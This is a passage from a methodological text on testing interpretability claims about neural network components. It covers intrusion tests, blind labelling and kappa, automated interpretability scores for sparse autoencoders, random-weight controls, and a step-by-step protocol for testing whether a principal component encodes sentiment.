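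Students who knew more about PCA did better on these questions (a correlation of 0.65). The knowledge test had only five questions, which were not very consistent with one another. It also always came first, so it may have reminded students of what they needed for the later questions. Students who took longer also tended to do better, so speed would have been a poor measure of understanding.

### Intruders and blind labels

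In the intrusion test that Musil and Mareček used for word vectors, people look for an intruder among a component's top items. The test works for any component whose examples people can inspect. If ten people each guess the answer to one five-item question about a component, the chance that at least five are correct is about 3%. A researcher who tests 50 meaningless components should therefore expect one or two to reach that score.

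The intruder has to resemble the other items in ways unrelated to the component. If it is the only rare word or the only long sentence, people can find it without understanding the component. Even a fair test shows only that the top items have something in common. If they are all complaints about hotels, the component might measure sentiment, travel or the length of the text. The shuffled-sequence task covers the component's whole range, but people can also pass it without being able to name what changes.

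In blind labelling, several raters see items with high, middle and low scores on a component and write a label for it, without knowing what the researcher expects or what the other raters wrote. This avoids the confirmation bias that Dey and colleagues warned about when they interpreted their own pictures. A second group can then check the labels by matching each one to its component.

Raw agreement between raters can be misleading. Suppose that two raters decide whether each of 50 components has a clear meaning. Each says yes to 80% of them, and they agree on 74%. Two raters who said yes at random 80% of the time would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

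$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.19 is poor. A high kappa wouldn't prove that a label is right, since all the raters see the same examples. If every enthusiastic review they see is about a comedy, they may all write "comedy" for a component that measures enthusiasm.

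### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its behaviour. In a forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In a counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and predict how changing the input would change it. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists both as human-grounded experiments, along with binary forced choice, in which people pick the better of two explanations. Forced choice is weaker evidence of understanding than the simulations because it measures preference.

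A prediction test needs a control group that sees the same inputs without the explanation. If a spam filter labels 90% of emails harmless, people who know nothing about it can score 90% by always answering "harmless".

The choice of inputs matters just as much. The model that predicts body weight multiplies arm length by 4.24 and ignores the legs. If participants are told that it uses overall limb length, predictions based on this wrong explanation still have a correlation of 0.95 with the model's, because people with long arms usually have long legs. The mistake becomes obvious for someone with an arm length of 1 and a leg length of −1, because the explanation implies an average weight while the model predicts 4.24 kg above average.

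Becker and colleagues passed a demanding test of this kind when they predicted that changing the pitch of a voice would make their network misclassify it. But correct predictions don't always require knowing the mechanism. Anyone who can do modular addition can predict the outputs of a network trained to do it, without knowing whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

In a test with real users, the comparison group should see the model's predictions without the explanation. If doctors diagnose better with both than with neither, the predictions alone could be the reason.

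### Automated interpretability scores

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Researchers therefore use language models for both halves of the test. One model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words of praise". The same model or another then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to score the predictions:

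- In simulation scoring, the model predicts the strength of the activation at each token. The score is based on the correlation with the real values.
- In detection scoring, it picks out the texts that contain an activating token.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

SAEBench's score is the share of texts that the judge model classifies correctly, which depends on how many of the texts activate the feature. If only two in ten do, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 80%.

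Detection and fuzzing suit sparse features, which are zero most of the time. A principal component's score is almost never exactly zero, so to use these tests the researcher has to choose a cut-off and describe the high and low ends of the component separately. Simulation needs no cut-off, so it is probably fairer to PCA.

The score also depends on which texts the judge sees, because a description may fit the strongest examples and miss the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore recomputed its scores using only random fragments of text, and concluded that the strongest examples did not account for its high scores.

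In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) score autoencoders without a language-model judge. Using 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, each pair about the same subject, they measure how differently the features respond to the two stories and how far the responses to each subject differ from the average. They add a sparsity term whose weight they chose to maximise agreement with SAEBench. Their ranking of autoencoders has a correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's, or 0.55 without this term. The test can therefore substitute for SAEBench with less computation, but neither benchmark shows that people would understand the features.

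### Do better scores mean better steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each autoencoder an automated interpretability score and an AxBench steering score, then checked whether the two scores ranked the autoencoders in the same order. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

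$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was stronger among the sparsest autoencoders (0.54), but it disappeared or reversed among those with the most active features. These figures are rough because there were only 15 autoencoders at each sparsity level.

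To find features that steer well, Wang and colleagues then amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence about the next token. Choosing the features with the largest changes at least doubled the average steering score in all three models, raising it from 0.13 to 0.33 in the smallest. The percentage improvement had almost no correlation with interpretability ($\tau = -0.07$), and they conclude that interpretability and usefulness are even less closely related for the most effective features.

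That conclusion is too strong, because a percentage improvement depends on the starting point. An autoencoder whose steering score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 100% but still steers better. Comparing interpretability with the final steering scores would be a more direct test. The original correlation still shows that an automated score is a poor substitute for a steering test.

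### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on what a network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, scores were similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

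Random weights don't erase the input. Suppose that an activation is a sum of feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ lists their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

Because the directions change but the strengths stay the same, a feature that is active only for the word "dog" can survive in a random network, and a language model can describe it correctly. Experiments with small artificial examples suggest that random networks may also make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues don't know which effect matters more in the language models.

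A different measure did separate the networks. For each feature, the researchers calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is token $j$'s share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated tokens also has an entropy of 2.08.

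The features of trained networks may still be meaningful, but a high average score is evidence of learning only if a copy of the network with random weights scores lower. The same control would work for PCA.

### Controls for any claim

Researchers can run the same test on random directions with about the same variance as the component to see what results to expect without a meaningful axis. They also need to account for how many comparisons they made. Comparing 50 components with 20 properties gives 1,000 combinations, and about 50 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if no component is related to any property. A match found this way needs to be tested on new data.

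A null model shows whether a pattern would appear anyway, like the waves that PCA produces from smooth data.

Refitting the PCA on resampled data shows whether the component is stable. The researcher should resample whole documents, because tokens from the same document are too similar to count as independent. For a single component, the comparison is the cosine between the old and new loadings, ignoring the sign. For a subspace of $k$ components, put the two sets of loadings in the columns of $P$ and $Q$. The singular values of

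$$P^\top Q$$

are the cosines of the $k$ angles between the subspaces. If PC1 and PC2 turn by 40 degrees within the same plane, each axis has a cosine of only 0.77 with its old version, but both singular values are 1. The plane is stable and the axes are not. If the new plane keeps PC1 and replaces PC2 with a perpendicular direction outside the old plane, the singular values are 1 and 0.

The average squared cosine between two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space is $k/d$, or about 0.013 for ten components in 768 dimensions. Almost any real data will exceed that, so a stable component may still have no meaning, as with the waves on genetic maps.

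Testing on held-out data from the same source shows whether a result was a coincidence. Testing on shifted data, from a different source or in a different style, shows whether it holds more widely. The bracket-matching network showed how easily a simplification can fail on shifted data. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small as the model completed sentences about two people, and found features that responded to particular names. With new names, unfamiliar words or reworded sentences, removing these features had much less effect on the output, even where they still responded to the same things. A test that checked only what activates the features would have missed this.

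Of these controls, only an intervention tests whether the network uses the direction. In Munigety's original sentences, removing a name feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 in log odds, which halves the odds. But with all fifteen name features removed, the model still chose the right name 98% of the time, so the features contributed to the answer but weren't necessary for it. More selective features also tended to have less effect when removed (a correlation of −0.56), so picking the features that look clearest can mean picking less important ones.

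### Testing "PC2 of this layer encodes sentiment"

Suppose a researcher runs PCA on a layer's activations at the last token of 5,000 film reviews, notices that reviews with high PC2 scores are often enthusiastic, and claims that PC2 encodes sentiment. The researcher has to define this claim before testing it. Here, "sentiment" means whether the writer liked the film, according to the star rating, and "encodes" means that PC2 mainly measures sentiment and that the network uses it.

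Munigety recommends writing down the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting data. Some possible results must count as failure. One of the paper's own hypotheses covered every outcome from no effect to complete dependence, so no result could have refuted it. The thresholds below are examples, and another researcher might choose stricter ones.

1. Resample the reviews 200 times, repeat the PCA, and compare each new PC2 with the original. If the cosine is below 0.9 (an angle of more than 26 degrees) in over 5% of the samples, the claim fails, because there is no stable PC2 to name. The plane of PC2 and PC3 may still be stable, but a claim about the plane would need its own tests.

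2. Apply the original loadings to 1,000 new reviews and calculate how often a positive review scores higher than a negative one. The claim fails if PC2 doesn't do better than 95% of random directions with similar variance. Then repeat the PCA on a copy of the network with random weights and choose its best component using the old reviews. If that component does as well on the new ones, the result is no evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment, because words like "great" and "awful" may be enough.

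3. Compare sentiment with other explanations listed in advance, such as length, genre and formality. If the average PC2 scores of equally many positive and negative reviews are one standard deviation apart, measured within each group, a positive review scores higher 76% of the time. Yet sentiment then explains only 20% of the variance in PC2. If genre explains 50%, "sentiment" is the wrong name. It is also wrong if "the film was good" and "the film was not good" get the same high score, since PC2 would then be responding to the word "good".

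4. Ask five raters to label PC2, several other components and some random directions, using reviews with high, middle and low scores. They must not know which direction is which or that the study is about sentiment. If most of them don't mention liking or disliking for PC2, or mention it just as often for the random directions, the axis isn't semantically interpretable as sentiment.

5. Repeat the second step with restaurant reviews and personal letters, using ratings from people who haven't seen the PC2 scores. If positive texts no longer score higher than negative ones, the general claim is false. The researcher could still defend a narrower one about film reviews.

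6. Add "Overall, the film was" to the end of each review and measure the odds that the network continues with "great" instead of "terrible". Then copy the PC2 score from a positive review into the run on a negative one, at the same position in the text as in the PCA. If this raises the odds no more than equally large changes along random directions, the experiment gives no support to the claim that the network uses PC2 for sentiment. If it changes unrelated predictions just as much, the effect isn't specific to sentiment. The researcher should also copy the whole activation, because a larger effect from PC2 alone would need an explanation. Finally, replace PC2 with its average. If nothing changes, the network doesn't need PC2 for this task, though it may use it alongside other directions that carry the same information.

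7. Show people new reviews with their PC2 scores and ask them to predict how the network's continuation will change when the researcher raises or lowers the score. Tell half of them that PC2 measures sentiment, and give the others the same examples without the name. If the first group predicts no better, the name hasn't helped them understand the network, even if PC2 has passed every other test.
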